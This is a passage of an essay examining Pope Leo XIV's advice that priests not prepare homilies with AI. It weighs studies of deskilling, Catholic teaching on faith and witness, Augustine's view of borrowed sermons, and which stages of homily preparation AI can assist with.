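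The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The clinics handled almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing else changes. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier rate without it, although that difference was not statistically significant.

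The drop was also oddly fast if the doctors were losing a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months, and they use this to rule out the passage of time as an explanation. By the same reasoning, three months with AI is unlikely to have erased decades of practice. They suggest instead that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a bad habit of attention, which is presumably easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

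A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, covering more than 4,700 colonoscopies, found no decline, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even on examinations without AI, and the weaker ones stayed level. The study came from a single centre, and developers of the AI system were on the research team, so it doesn't cancel out the Polish result, but three years is a much better test of lasting deskilling than three months.

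Among programmers, the results depend on who is using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. It looked for signs that they were letting AI do their practice problems. Stronger signs went with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that these competitions forbid AI, so the people who qualify are those who use it alongside practice rather than in place of it.

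Confidence may be part of the difference. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 office and professional workers. The workers reported less critical thinking the more they trusted AI with a task, and more critical thinking the more they trusted their own ability. Many said that their effort had moved from doing the work to checking it and fitting it together. These are people's own impressions, and a survey can't show whether trusting AI leads people to think less or the reverse. The survey also included only people who used AI tools at least once a week, as THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) notes.

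### A priest who preaches every week

The participants in these studies were pupils, students, programmers, doctors, teachers and office workers. None were preachers, so applying the results to priests takes some guesswork.

The young priests in Leo's audience have the most reason to worry. A new priest prepares at least fifty Sunday homilies a year, and this is probably how he learns to find one point in a difficult reading and explain it to his parishioners. If a chatbot writes them from his first week, he practises only reading aloud. He would be in much the same position as the Turkish pupils with GPT Base, and his homilies might sound good enough to hide how little he had learned.

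For a priest with thirty years' experience, the evidence is much less clear. He may lose nothing, as in Okumura's study, or he may become careless in the weeks when he works without AI. The Codeforces result suggests that it helps to have occasions when one must perform without AI, but priests have few formal ones, since nobody examines their preaching after seminary.

How a priest uses AI probably matters more than whether he uses it. A priest who prints out a finished text resembles the programmers who had AI write everything. One who asks AI what a parable would have meant to its first hearers, then writes the homily himself, resembles the programmers who asked only about concepts and scored about as well as those who used no AI. Leo's advice against "preparing" homilies with AI covers both uses, but his muscle argument really only works against the first.

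The nearest comparison to a preacher and his congregation may be a teacher and a class. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary-school teachers in Turkey an AI tool. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. Walker and colleagues, who include this experiment in their review, caution that it doesn't prove the unrevised materials caused these effects. In an earlier English study, AI cut teachers' preparation time with no detectable loss in lesson-plan quality. Neither study measured whether the teachers themselves got worse at preparing lessons, as Leo's argument implies they would.

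A diocese could test this directly by randomly assigning volunteer priests to prepare homilies with or without AI for a year. All of them would then write a homily without AI on the same reading, and listeners who don't know which group each priest was in would rate the results.

### Calculators, books and assistants

People have handed mental work to tools and to each other for thousands of years, and someone has usually objected. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Some of these critics were right about the loss, since few people today can recite a long poem from memory. But hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back, so weakening a skill is not enough to condemn a tool. Leo's argument also depends on the premise that this particular skill is worth keeping.

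One common reply is that AI takes over far more of the work. Someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, and a preacher with a Bible commentary still has to write the homily. Generative AI can do the whole task, including what *AI is in nearly every classroom* calls the intellectual work that students are supposed to learn to do themselves. This is true, but human assistants can do the whole task too. Politicians have speechwriters, and priests could buy finished homilies long before ChatGPT. AI has made getting a finished text cheaper and more convenient.

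The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Lee and colleagues cite, gives a better reply. She pointed out that automation usually takes over the routine cases and leaves the exceptions to a human, who is then out of practice when an exception arises because the routine cases were what kept them in practice. She was writing about machines long before language models existed, and Lee and colleagues describe her point in terms of "cognitive musculature".

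A priest's work is full of exceptions. A teenager in the parish dies on Saturday night and the family is at Mass on Sunday morning, or a woman at a hospital bedside asks him why God let this happen. He can't stop to consult a chatbot, so he has to find his own words. If he practises for this by preparing ordinary Sunday homilies, he has a good reason to keep doing it even in weeks when AI would write a better one. None of the studies above measured how far this kind of practice carries over to such moments. And since Leo asked only for "a little" exercise, a priest might get enough by writing three homilies out of four and leaving the fourth to AI. The muscle argument doesn't rule this out, but Leo's other reason, that AI can't share faith, would apply to the fourth homily as much as to the rest.

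## Can a text written by AI share faith?

Leo's second reason is that a true homily shares the faith, which he says AI will never be able to do. No experiment can test a claim about what AI will never do, so the argument depends on what Catholics mean by a homily and by faith.

### The missing premise

Leo's words contain a short argument:

1. To give a true homily is to share the faith.
2. Only someone who has faith can share it.
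3. AI has no faith.
4. Therefore AI cannot give a true homily.

This argument works well against a machine that preaches, like the one in Fürth. But Leo was talking to priests who might write a homily with AI and then deliver it themselves. Such a priest would still be a believer, and the four steps don't show that he can't share his faith in words a program put together. To apply to him, the argument needs two more premises: that the homily should show the congregation the preacher's own faith, and that a text AI wrote for him can't do this.

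Leo supplied the first premise almost immediately, when he said that "people want to see your faith". This is literally a claim about what people want, but he clearly thought they were right to want it. Most of the disagreement is about the other premise, which he never stated.

The word "faith" also changes meaning during the argument. Theologians distinguish between what Christians believe, such as the statements in the Creed, and the trust in God with which a person believes it. A printed catechism or a chatbot can pass on the statements, but only someone who trusts God can show others that trust. The second step of the argument is therefore true only if "faith" means personal trust, and the argument works only if a homily has to share faith in that sense.

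The rest of the Mass gives some reason to think that people can express their own faith in borrowed words. After the Sunday homily, the priest recites a creed that bishops drew up in the fourth century, and people still take him to be professing his own faith. Catholics also pray the psalms, which are older still, to express their own joys and complaints. Leo's defenders can answer that the Church fixes nearly all the other words of the Mass and could have supplied homilies too if it wanted priests to read someone else's text, but it leaves them free to find their own words.

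### Witnesses and teachers

The idea that a preacher should show his own faith was familiar in papal teaching long before Leo. Paul VI wrote in *Evangelii Nuntiandi* (1975), a letter on spreading the Gospel, that modern man "listens more willingly to witnesses than to teachers", and that when people do listen to teachers, it is because the teachers are also witnesses. A witness, in this sense, shows others his faith by his life and words.

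Paul VI similarly wrote that a homily helps to spread the Gospel "to the extent that it expresses the profound faith of the sacred minister". This is very close to Leo's premise, but "to the extent" makes it a matter of degree. A homily that expresses little of the priest's faith would do less good, but it would still be a homily. Leo's phrase "a true homily" suggests a sharper distinction between what counts as a homily and what doesn't.

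Paul VI's more famous remark about witnesses supports Leo XIV's advice less than it seems to, because Paul was writing about how Christians live. His examples of witness were poverty, detachment and freedom in the face of worldly power, and he recalled Saint Peter's remark that a good life can win people over without a word. A priest could give this kind of witness at hospital beds all week, and his parishioners would have seen his faith even if he read out somebody else's text on Sunday. Leo used "witness" in much the same way in his first answer to the Roman clergy, when he said that a young priest's witness is to offer young people "a model of life".

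Francis wrote that a preacher must let the biblical text move him before deciding what to say, and should ask God what it requires him to change in his own life. He warned that a common way to avoid this is to think about what the text means for other people. He called a preacher who never gives the text time to challenge him "a false prophet, a fraud, a shallow impostor".

AI makes that kind of avoidance very easy, because a chatbot will apply Sunday's Gospel to commuters, widows and tired parents without the priest having to apply it to himself. But Francis was condemning the lack of prayer, and a priest who borrows words may still pray. He might pray over a passage every morning for a week, then tell a chatbot what had struck him and ask it to write the homily. Francis's harshest words better fit a priest who writes every word himself but doesn't pray at all.

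Another passage in Francis's letter better supports the claim that priests should write the text themselves. He compared a preacher to a mother talking to her child, and thought that even a rather tedious homily would bear fruit if it had her closeness and warmth. He wrote that dialogue is more than communicating a truth, because the people in it share themselves. On this view, a homily resembles a letter of condolence. Someone who learns that a chatbot wrote a friend's letter may feel let down, however well phrased it was, because part of such a letter's value is that the friend sat down and thought about them.

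Francis wrote that people give quiet time only to what they love. Hershael York, a Baptist teacher of preaching quoted in Fortune (2023), thought that lazy pastors might be tempted to use AI, "but not the great shepherds", who love preaching and love their people. But a priest with three parishes may love his people and still be short of time. Yet a parishioner could reasonably care whether her priest spent part of his week thinking about her and her neighbours, even if she would never notice the difference in the text.

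### The Church's faith and the preacher's own story

The Vatican's *Homiletic Directory* (2014), a handbook for preachers, complicates the idea that people should see the priest's own faith. It lists things a homily is not: a talk on an abstract topic, a detailed study of the Bible, a religion lesson or the preacher's personal witness. A homily may include all of these, but none should take it over. According to the handbook, personal stories can move people deeply, but listeners should hear what the whole Church believes, not only the preacher's own experiences.

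A preacher doesn't have to live up to everything he says, but listeners should be able to sense that he believes in the power of God. He is preaching Christ and not himself, so he can describe a holiness he has not reached without being a hypocrite. Leo's criticism of priests who count their followers fits this distinction.

A priest who uses AI could find some support here. If the homily mainly expresses what the Church believes, a language model can often state that clearly, and a priest who agrees with every sentence can say it with conviction. His listeners may sense his belief from his voice and face, as they do when he reads the Gospel.

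On the other side, the *Directory* repeats an older rule that the homily must be "truly the fruit of meditation". It treats study as invaluable but prayer as essential, and it describes the homily as an act of worship as well as instruction. Many early bishops ended theirs with words of praise to God and an "Amen", as if finishing a prayer. A person has to do the praising, though a priest could perhaps do it with a chatbot's text, as he does with the written prayers of the Mass. But that text can't be the fruit of his meditation if he hasn't meditated.

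The second half of the handbook goes through the main seasons of the Church's year and suggests what a preacher might do with the readings. It presents these as sketches, not sample homilies, but the difference is sometimes small. The sketch for Holy Thursday takes the Bible's account of the Passover lamb phrase by phrase and applies each one to the people in the church, in sentences that begin with "we". A priest could read it aloud almost unchanged. Evidently the Vatican saw no harm in giving a preacher ideas, and even some wording, provided that he did the rest of the work.

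### Why the Vatican thinks AI has no faith

The official case that AI lacks faith is in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in the last months of Francis's papacy. According to the note, AI can produce text that readers can't distinguish from a person's, but this doesn't amount to thinking, and people who call a machine intelligent are judging its answers while ignoring how it arrived at them. The note describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person and growing through a body, relationships and a personal history, so a device that only processes data can't learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset as a person can.

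Faith involves entrusting oneself to God, a decision that, according to the Vatican note, "engages the whole person", including the will. A language model can explain this decision or write a moving account of someone making it, but on this view it has no life of its own to entrust to God.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could believe anything. Some agree with the Vatican that a program that processes symbols does not understand them, and so cannot believe what it writes. Others, called functionalists, think a belief is any state that plays the right part in reasoning and action, so a capable enough machine could have beliefs, perhaps religious ones. Leo's advice hardly depends on this disagreement, because even if a machine had faith, it would not be the priest's faith.

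The Vatican also insists that AI is a tool, not a person, and that people who use it are responsible for what they delegate to it. A priest who uses AI could therefore argue that the homily is his, just as a letter belongs to the person who wrote it and not to the pen. But AI, unlike a pen, chooses words, and the more of them it chooses, the less the priest's responsibility for the text shows that it came from his faith.

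### Augustine on borrowed sermons

The best argument against Leo's position comes from St. Augustine (354–430), a North African bishop and one of the most influential Christian writers outside the Bible. Leo belongs to the religious order named after Augustine and led it for twelve years.

The last part of Augustine's *On Christian Doctrine*, which he finished in about 426, is a guide to preaching. In one chapter, he notes that some men speak well but cannot compose anything to say. If they memorise what a wise and eloquent person has written and deliver it to the people, he does not blame them, "supposing them to do it without deception". He even sees an advantage in this, because when many preachers deliver the words of one good teacher, they don't contradict each other.

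Augustine then answered an objection from the Book of Jeremiah, where God condemns people who steal his words from one another. He argued that a thief takes what belongs to someone else, but the word of God belongs to everyone who obeys it. The real thief, he said, is a preacher who speaks well and lives badly, because the good words have nothing to do with his life.

This led him to a case similar to using AI to write a homily. An eloquent but wicked man, he wrote, may compose a sermon for a good man who is not eloquent. The wicked man produces something that was never his, and the good man "receives from another what really belongs to himself". Believers who cannot write their own sermons make the words theirs by living according to them.

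If Augustine was right, borrowed words can express the preacher's own faith, and Leo's unstated premise is false. The way a preacher lives connects him to his sermon, and it doesn't matter much who wrote the words.

Two chapters earlier in *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine argued that even a preacher with a deceitful heart can do his listeners good, because true believers obey God rather than the preacher. But such preachers would help many more people if they lived as they preached, he added, since people use their teachers' bad example as an excuse. He took a similar view of sacraments, and spent years arguing against the Donatists, North African Christians who thought sacraments from unworthy clergy were worthless.

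Preachers still use the chapter. Gentle Reformation's *Augustine on Using Another Preacher's Material* (2015) applies it to the sermons that fill blogs and ministry websites. The first rule it draws from Augustine is that a preacher whose conscience objects to using another man's work should not do it. This is sensible advice, but Augustine did not give it there. He wrote that a man who can't preach wisely at all should let his way of living be his sermon.

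Two details limit how far a priest can rely on Augustine to justify using a chatbot. Augustine was excusing men who could not compose a sermon, whereas the priests in Leo's audience had all trained to write their own, so being busy would not put them in the same position. In the next chapter, he told borrowers to pray for the author before receiving the sermon, so that God would give the author what they hoped to get from him. Augustine evidently pictured a sermon passing from God through one person to another. A priest can pray before he uses ChatGPT, but he has no author to pray for.

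### Sermons for a good night's sleep

Churches used this permission heavily for more than a thousand years. Van Oort notes in a study of Augustine's preaching that his sermons became widely influential because others passed them on and adapted them. In the sixth century Caesarius, bishop of Arles in southern Gaul, sent other clergy collections of sermons to use, many of them reworked from Augustine. In 529 a council he led ruled that if a priest was too ill to preach, deacons should read out homilies by the Church Fathers, the leading writers of the early Church.

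By the fifteenth century, priests could get a set of sermons for the whole year. A German Franciscan, John of Werden, compiled a popular collection known as *Dormi secure*, or "Sleep soundly". A priest who owned it could sleep without worrying about what to say on Sunday.

Protestants also have a tradition in which pastors sometimes preach another pastor's work. Patheos' *The Ethical Problems with AI Sermons* gives the example of Martin Luther, who published sermons for the Sundays of the year. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of official homilies, and clergy without a licence to preach had to read from it.

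This history makes it hard to argue that a homily is real only if the preacher wrote it. But most of these collections were meant to make up for a shortage of clergy who could preach well, and in England also to control what the clergy taught. Few bishops would have called them ideal. Today's homily services instead serve priests who have studied preaching but are short of time. Chatbots appeal to the same priests, who have more in common with the owner of *Dormi secure* than with the sick priest of 529.

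### Does the author have to believe?

An obvious reply to these precedents is that the borrowed words came from believers. Augustine, Caesarius and Luther meant what they wrote, so a congregation that heard their sermons received somebody's faith, even if it wasn't the local priest's. An AI-written homily may have no author who believed its words.

This is a real difference, but Augustine's example of the wicked author makes it hard to rely on. If a good man can make a wicked man's sermon his own, a true sermon doesn't need a holy author. Leo's defenders could say that even a wicked man understands what he writes and means it to be about God, while AI, according to the Vatican, does neither. Augustine never had to consider a text that no person had composed, so nobody can be sure how he would have judged it.

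An AI-written homily has human sources. The Vatican itself calls AI a product of human intelligence, and a language model learns to write sermons from the work of many preachers, most of whom presumably believed what they said. But none of those preachers wrote the new homily or can take responsibility for it. A priest who reads out Luther or Augustine can rely on the author's learning and reputation. With AI he has to vouch for every sentence himself, so a conscientious priest may have more to check than his medieval predecessor did.

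### Making the words his own

Augustine's test is whether the preacher lives in harmony with the words. A good priest may pass it before he sees the text. If a chatbot writes that Christians should forgive their enemies, and the priest has forgiven his, he already lives by those words and can say them honestly.

The work a priest puts into the text also matters. The preacher Augustine describes, who borrowed another's sermon, had to learn it by heart, which meant spending hours on someone else's sentences. A priest who prints out a homily ten minutes before Mass barely knows it. The more a priest questions the draft, cuts what he doesn't believe and adds what he saw in the parish that week, the more it expresses his own faith.

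Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Are AI-Generated Homilies Suitable for the Edification and Flourishing of the Catholic Faithful?* distinguishes between AI that assists the homilist and AI that replaces his own initiative. Leo's argument about faith is much stronger against replacement than against assistance. A priest who only reads out a text that AI wrote gives the congregation very little of himself, even if every sentence is orthodox. If he only used AI to fix a clumsy opening, he has hidden none of his faith from them, and it would be odd to deny that the homily is a true one.

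A more radical view is that sole authorship was never so important. *Augustine and the Posthuman Writer*, an academic article that draws on Augustine's *Confessions*, argues that fears about AI-assisted writing are misguided and defends a "weak authorship" that people and machines can share. The *Confessions* suits this argument because Augustine wrote it as a prayer and filled it with phrases from the psalms, showing that a person can speak sincerely in other people's words. But he chose those phrases himself to tell God about his own life, which is not quite the same as having something else choose them for him.

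A priest cannot make some AI-written sentences his own. Asked for a touching homily on grief, a chatbot may write, "When my father was dying, I sat by his bed and prayed." If that never happened, a priest who reads it out is lying, however holy his life is. Invented emotion is a milder case. A critic in Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025) feared that a sermon run through ChatGPT could manipulate people's emotions, since the feelings in it would come from "just a machine". A priest can avoid this by cutting every feeling he hasn't had, though this may leave little of the draft.

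### Honesty about who wrote it

Augustine's condition about deception is less clear in the Latin than in the English translation. The Latin, *si eam personam gerunt*, literally means something like "if they play that part". This could mean that the preacher must present himself as the speaker and not pose as the author, which is close to "without deception", or just that he must keep to the role of a preacher. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Augustine wanted preachers to name their sources. But elsewhere he condemned every form of lying, so he is unlikely to have let a preacher claim to have written a borrowed sermon.

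Silence about who wrote a homily is harder to judge than a false claim, because it misleads people only if they assume something untrue. An English clergyman who read from the official book of homilies in 1547 deceived nobody by not naming the author. Voters likewise know that politicians have speechwriters. A Catholic congregation today is more likely to assume that the priest prepared his own homily, since the Church tells him to draw it from his own prayer and study. If he lets them assume this while he reads out a chatbot's work, he misleads them.

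Some people would call this plagiarism. Patheos accepts the word but argues that it fits badly, because there is no author to steal from, American courts have refused copyright to purely AI-generated material, and AI is not a neighbour whom false witness could harm. The argument about theft is sound, but the one about false witness overlooks the congregation, who are neighbours too and might be deceived.

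Thomas Long, an American professor of preaching, had already criticised preachers who treat online sermons as free for anyone to use. Reid discusses his argument in relation to AI in *ChatGPT and the Witness of Preaching*. Long thought that giving credit not only keeps a preacher out of trouble but is also "part of bearing witness to the gospel". A preacher asks people to take his word on matters they mostly can't check. If they find out that he misled them about something as small as who wrote the homily, they have some reason to doubt what else he tells them.

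The Vatican also considers it immoral to use AI to deceive people, for instance in education or personal relationships, but its note doesn't treat every unannounced use of AI as deception. A priest who asked a chatbot about a Greek word doesn't need to announce it, just as he doesn't need to mention using a dictionary. If AI wrote most of the homily, he should probably say so.

Rabbi Franklin disclosed that he hadn't written his sermon, although he waited until the end to name ChatGPT. Nobody left with a false belief about who wrote it, so he met any reasonable standard of honesty. But disclosing that AI wrote a text doesn't make the text an expression of the preacher's faith. If a priest announced every Sunday that AI had written his homily, he would deceive no one, but his parishioners could still fairly ask what he believed about the Gospel he had just read to them.

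## Which parts of homily preparation AI can do

Leo told the priests not to "prepare" homilies with AI, and preparing a homily involves several different jobs. One example is the homily for the following Sunday, 22 February 2026. The Gospel was Matthew 4:1–11, in which Jesus fasts in the desert for forty days and the devil tempts him to turn stones into bread, to throw himself off the temple so that angels will catch him, and to worship the devil in exchange for all the kingdoms of the world. Jesus answers each temptation with a line of scripture. Congregations also heard the story of Adam and Eve and a passage in which Paul compares Adam with Christ.

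### Prayer and first reading

A priest who asks AI what he should notice in Matthew 4:1–11 would get, in seconds, a sensible and probably accurate list of what readers usually notice. If he sees that list before he has thought about the passage himself, he may find it hard to notice anything else.

*Forming Hearts and Voices for the Word* (Manalo, 2026), a guide for Catholic preachers, recommends AI for many tasks but not for the first stage, prayer and reflection on the readings. Manalo wants the preacher to pray with the readings first and to name, without typing anything, what most unsettles, challenges or consoles him. *Homily Helper, Catholic AI* (The Word This Week, 2026), a web page that offers priests a chatbot called Catholic Assistant, also tells them to begin with prayer. Both of Leo's reasons apply here, because a priest who skips this stage hasn't thought about the passage and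 has no response of his own to share.

### Research

Next the priest might ask where Jesus' three replies come from. They are from Deuteronomy 8:3, 6:16 and 6:13 (Hamm, 2026, *Testing … One Two Three*). In those chapters, Moses looks back on how God tested Israel in the wilderness. This is useful to a preacher because it suggests that Jesus is going through Israel's test again and passing it. An AI model will very likely get this right, and the priest can check it in two minutes with a Bible.

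Other mistakes are harder to catch. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons*, an NPR story from July 2025, warned that AI could make up entire biblical quotations. A priest can look those up, but few priests own enough of Augustine's works to check a line attributed to him. Doctrinal errors are even harder to spot. If a priest asks for a relatable version of the temptation story, the model may produce one in which Jesus badly wanted to give in and nearly did. The Letter to the Hebrews, which Bible Claret's *First Sunday of Lent* quotes on this point, describes him as tempted in every way people are, "yet without sinning".

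Catholic companies have built tools to reduce such errors. The best known is Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in July 2023. It searches a database of more than 28,000 Catholic texts for passages related to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer with citations. According to Zeale, a similar tool called MagisAI can adjust its answers to any level from a ten-year-old's to a graduate's.

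In *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, Ang (2025) put three difficult questions to Magisterium AI and several other chatbots. One was about popes in the 1400s who let certain abbots who were not bishops ordain monks. ChatGPT replied that such ordinations would be invalid, which the Church has never declared. Magisterium AI avoided this mistake and gave a plausible explanation of the exceptions, but it cited only the code of canon law. A priest who sees citations in an answer might therefore wrongly assume that they cover all of it. Ang ran most of these tests in January 2025, on systems that are now out of date, and Longbeard had given him access to its internal documents. Its chief executive, Matthew Harvey Sanders, has acknowledged that the answers "are not always perfect".

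Leo's reasons count no more against this kind of research than against reading a commentary. Daniel Bogard, a rabbi in St. Louis who teaches other rbbis to use AI, told NPR that arguing with it over a text helps him understand the text better than he would alone. He compared this to *chavrutah*, the Jewish practice of studying in pairs, but added that the real point of *chavrutah* is to understand one's partner and oneself. Studying together, as Leo advises priests to do, can also give them this understanding, which is an advantage over studying with a chatbot.

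### Choosing a theme

The page from The Word This Week is an example of what AI produces when someone asks it for a theme. The page still displays the request, with a row of x's where the name of the Sunday should be. The request was for topics suited to five kinds of congregation: families, students and young adults, people committed to social justice, traditional Catholics, and busy professionals. Each topic had to include an opening hook, a connection to scripture and an application.

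The results are competent. Families hear about a "sneaky voice" that speaks to Eve in the garden and to Jesus in the desert. Students hear that the devil's first word to Jesus is "if", as in "If you are the Son of God", and that they too live under a series of ifs about grades, internships and likes. Many priests would be glad to have thought of the point about "if", but they could also have found something close to it in the *Pastoral kit Lent 2026* from the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Under "Ideas for the Homily", the kit notes that the devil attacks Jesus' identity, then discusses the voices of success and comparison that people hear today.

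The website's ideas are generic. Its list of what the assistant can do includes hooks about "the Samaritan woman", who appears in the Gospel reading two Sundays later. Working Preacher's *Preaching and AI* says that AI-written sermons sound like an "anybody" message to generic people. It suggests taking advantage of this by asking a chatbot for the obvious sermon on a passage and then doing something different.

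Leo preached on these readings that Sunday at a parish next to Rome's main railway station. According to USCCB's *God offers new possibilities, not prohibitions, with his invitation to love* (2026), the parish includes students, immigrants, the elderly, and people without homes or work. AsiaNews' *Every war is a wound inflicted on the entire human family* (2026) reports that he spoke of the area's contradictions, including its potential for good and its "rampant violence". His theme was baptism as a gift that meets human freedom. Later that day, in his *Angelus* (2026), Leo spoke about the same Gospel to the crowd in St Peter's Square, but focused on Jesus' hunger and the struggle against temptation that everyone shares. Both themes fit the Gospel, so the preacher has to choose one for the people in front of him.

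A priest can get better suggestions from AI by describing his parish, but he often has to keep private the details that would most help him fit a homily to his listeners. Paul Hoffman, an evangelical pastor in Rhode Island, asked NPR whether AI knows about the miscarriage, the divorce and the abuse in a congregation. A priest may know about them, but he shouldn't type them into a chatbot. Manalo warns against giving AI systems confidential information, and a priest may not repeat to anyone what he hears in confession.

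Leo's first reason applies more to this stage than to research, because finding one point in a difficult text is a large part of the thinking. His second reason applies if the priest takes a theme because it came first on the list, but not if the theme strikes him as true and he prays about it.

### The outline

The Word This Week says its assistant "will NOT write a homily for you", but a priest who accepts everything the assistant offers only has to fill in the remaining sentences. It offers a central claim, three or four supporting points, an opening hook, illustrations, a closing prayer, and a detailed outline with time cues and suggested transitions.

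An outline for this Gospel is easy to write. The website matches the bread with fasting, the leap from the temple with prayer, and the kingdoms with giving to the poor. This is tidy and sound, but it gives people three things to remember, and a good homily usually has one main idea. Regular churchgoers have probably also heard it before.

The same page carries a reply to Leo, labelled as AI-assisted, which calls AI a "sparring partner" that exercises the priest's mind. That description is fair if the priest writes his own outline and asks the AI which points don't follow from the text, because he then has to defend the outline or fix it. He doesn't get that exercise if he asks the AI to write the outline for him.

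### The draft

A priest can get a full draft just by describing what he wants. A sample prompt that The Word This Week published for Palm Sunday begins "Act as an experienced, engaging Catholic priest". He could add the Gospel, a length and a few facts about the parish, and have a homily within minutes.

*Clergy Grapple With the Ethics of Using AI to Write Sermons*, Prichep's report for NPR, describes how Naomi Sease Carriker, the pastor of a Lutheran church in Burnsville, North Carolina, had ChatGPT write a sermon. She compared a sermon to "a mini research paper" due every week, and said that some weeks "life is just a lot". In one such week, she gave ChatGPT the Bible reading and a few blog posts about it that she admired, and it produced a 900-word sermon in less than thirty seconds. She thought the sermon was really good, but she also thought, "This feels wrong," and did not preach it.

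Better software wouldn't have changed her mind, because she already liked the text. Her account also raises a problem of attribution, which she didn't mention. The draft presumably drew on the blog posts, and a preacher who reads out such a draft can't properly credit the bloggers because she can't easily tell which ideas or phrases are theirs.

Carriker still uses AI to start a draft or give a finished one a good conclusion. "Why wouldn't the Holy Spirit work through AI?" she asked. Most Christians would agree that God can work through anything, but that doesn't tell a preacher how to prepare. Her choice of tasks is also debatable. Starting is the hardest part for many writers, so help there saves the most effort and probably also removes the most practice. The conclusion is often where a preacher asks people to do something, and that request should come from the preacher if any part of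 the sermon should.

Brad East, a theologian in Texas, doesn't want pastors to preach from a Bible they don't study, and told NPR that "the drudgery is part of the point". Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest and former Silicon Valley engineer, said in America Magazine's *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026) that if a priest gets up and talks without having spent time on his homily, ChatGPT or Claude will "do a better job than you". He is very likely right, but he was comparing AI with a priest who hadn't prepared at all. McGuire also doesn't want priests to ignore the technology. In September he told the clergy of Los Angeles that they "cannot stand on the sidelines" (Cisneros, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s Fr. Brendan McGuire tells LA priests to engage with AI*).

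Both of Leo's reasons are at their strongest against a complete draft.

### Editing and translation

AI is much less controversial once the priest has written his own text. In his sample prompts, Manalo asks how young Catholics who are struggling with doubt might hear a homily, and how long it would take to deliver in a large cathedral. He also suggests using AI to find passages that are too long or abstract, and to check whether the central theme is clear. For a homily on the desert Gospel, AI might point out that the preacher spends four minutes on Deuteronomy before he says anything about people today.

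The main danger is that the priest accepts so many small improvements that the homily no longer sounds like him. Manalo suggests that the priest rewrite any useful AI phrase in his own voice, out loud. He also proposes a good test of honesty, which is whether the priest would preach the line without hesitation if someone asked where it came from. A model's prediction of how a doubting twenty-year-old would react is only a guess, and in most parishes the priest could ask one directly.

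Translation is useful in a parish like the one by the station, where people come from many countries. A priest can ask AI for his homily in Spanish, or for short Spanish summaries between the English sections, as Manalo suggests. If he doesn't know the language, a parishioner who does should check the result first. Leo's reasons hardly apply to translation. The Vatican published that Sunday's text, *Homily of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), in seven languages, and readers take the Polish version as an expression of the pope's faith, not the translator's.

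### Delivery

AI can also help a priest speak better. Lumen Homily, a service listed on its website as "coming soon", would let priests upload recordings of their homilies after Mass and receive private coaching. Manalo doubts that AI can judge tone of voice or how a congregation receives a homily. Current models can comment on a speaker's pace and pauses, but they can't see how the congregation reacts. Leo's first reason would favour coaching, because it gets the priest to practise more.

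Those who defend AI drafts rely heavily on this stage. In its reply to Leo, the website The Word This Week agrees that AI can never share faith but points out that the priest still does the preaching. It argues that he gives an AI-assisted draft heart and soul if he prays over it and delivers it with conviction. It compares AI to the pipe organ, which some churchmen once distrusted and the Second Vatican Council praised. The comparison is imperfect because AI drafts the homily itself, while an organ only plays music that someone has composed.

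### Cameli and Sanders

*Priests* (Cameli, 2026), an article in the Jesuit magazine America, is the best-argued Catholic case against AI homilies since Leo's remark. Louis Cameli, a Chicago priest, begins by conceding that AI can be accurate. A friend of his heard a well-organised homily in another city and felt that AI had written it. Cameli then asked ChatGPT what he himself had written about synodality, the idea that the whole Church should listen and discern together. In about a minute, ChatGPT produced a three-page report with no errors, which summarised his work better than he could have.

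Cameli nevertheless agrees with Leo, though he thinks the pope's point "needs more development". In his view, preaching passes on a person, Jesus Christ, from one believer to another, and information is only part of it. He cites Thomas Aquinas's phrase about handing on to others what one has contemplated. He adds, as Leo did not, that preaching is an act of intimacy. The priest reveals himself, and his people sense whether he believes what he is saying. Preaching is also public, and Cameli thinks AI cannot sustain this combination of the intimate and the public.

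The point about intimacy adds to the argument by explaining what a priest might gain by hiding behind a borrowed text. Cameli's claim that people can sense belief has weaker support, because nobody checked whether the priest in the other city had used AI. He may have written a dull homily himself.

Cameli's practical conclusion is fairly mild. He asks the Church to keep assessing whether each means of communication can carry the personal side of preaching, which would allow a priest to look up Deuteronomy with a chatbot. But he applies his principle more widely than Leo did, to parents, teachers and catechists. The Lamp's *A Disembodied Gospel* is stricter than Cameli and argues that even an AI-assisted homily loses a shepherd's love for his sheep.

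Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes Magisterium AI, argues for using the technology in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), an interview with the Catholic news site Crux. He thinks AI could be one of the greatest means of evangelization in history, as printing was, and that ignoring it would leave people without truths that others have received. He also argues that bans only drive people to personal AI accounts that nobody in the Church can see. He acknowledges the dangers of models that simulate affection, systems with a built-in worldview that differs from the Church's, and forgery. Sanders sells Catholic AI, and Crux disclosed that Longbeard had sponsored the site for many years.

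His point about secrecy is plausible. Carriker said that clergy already talk about AI in hushed tones, and she decided not to preach the draft because of her conscience, not a ban. But his point supports talking openly about AI more than it supports buying a Catholic version of it.

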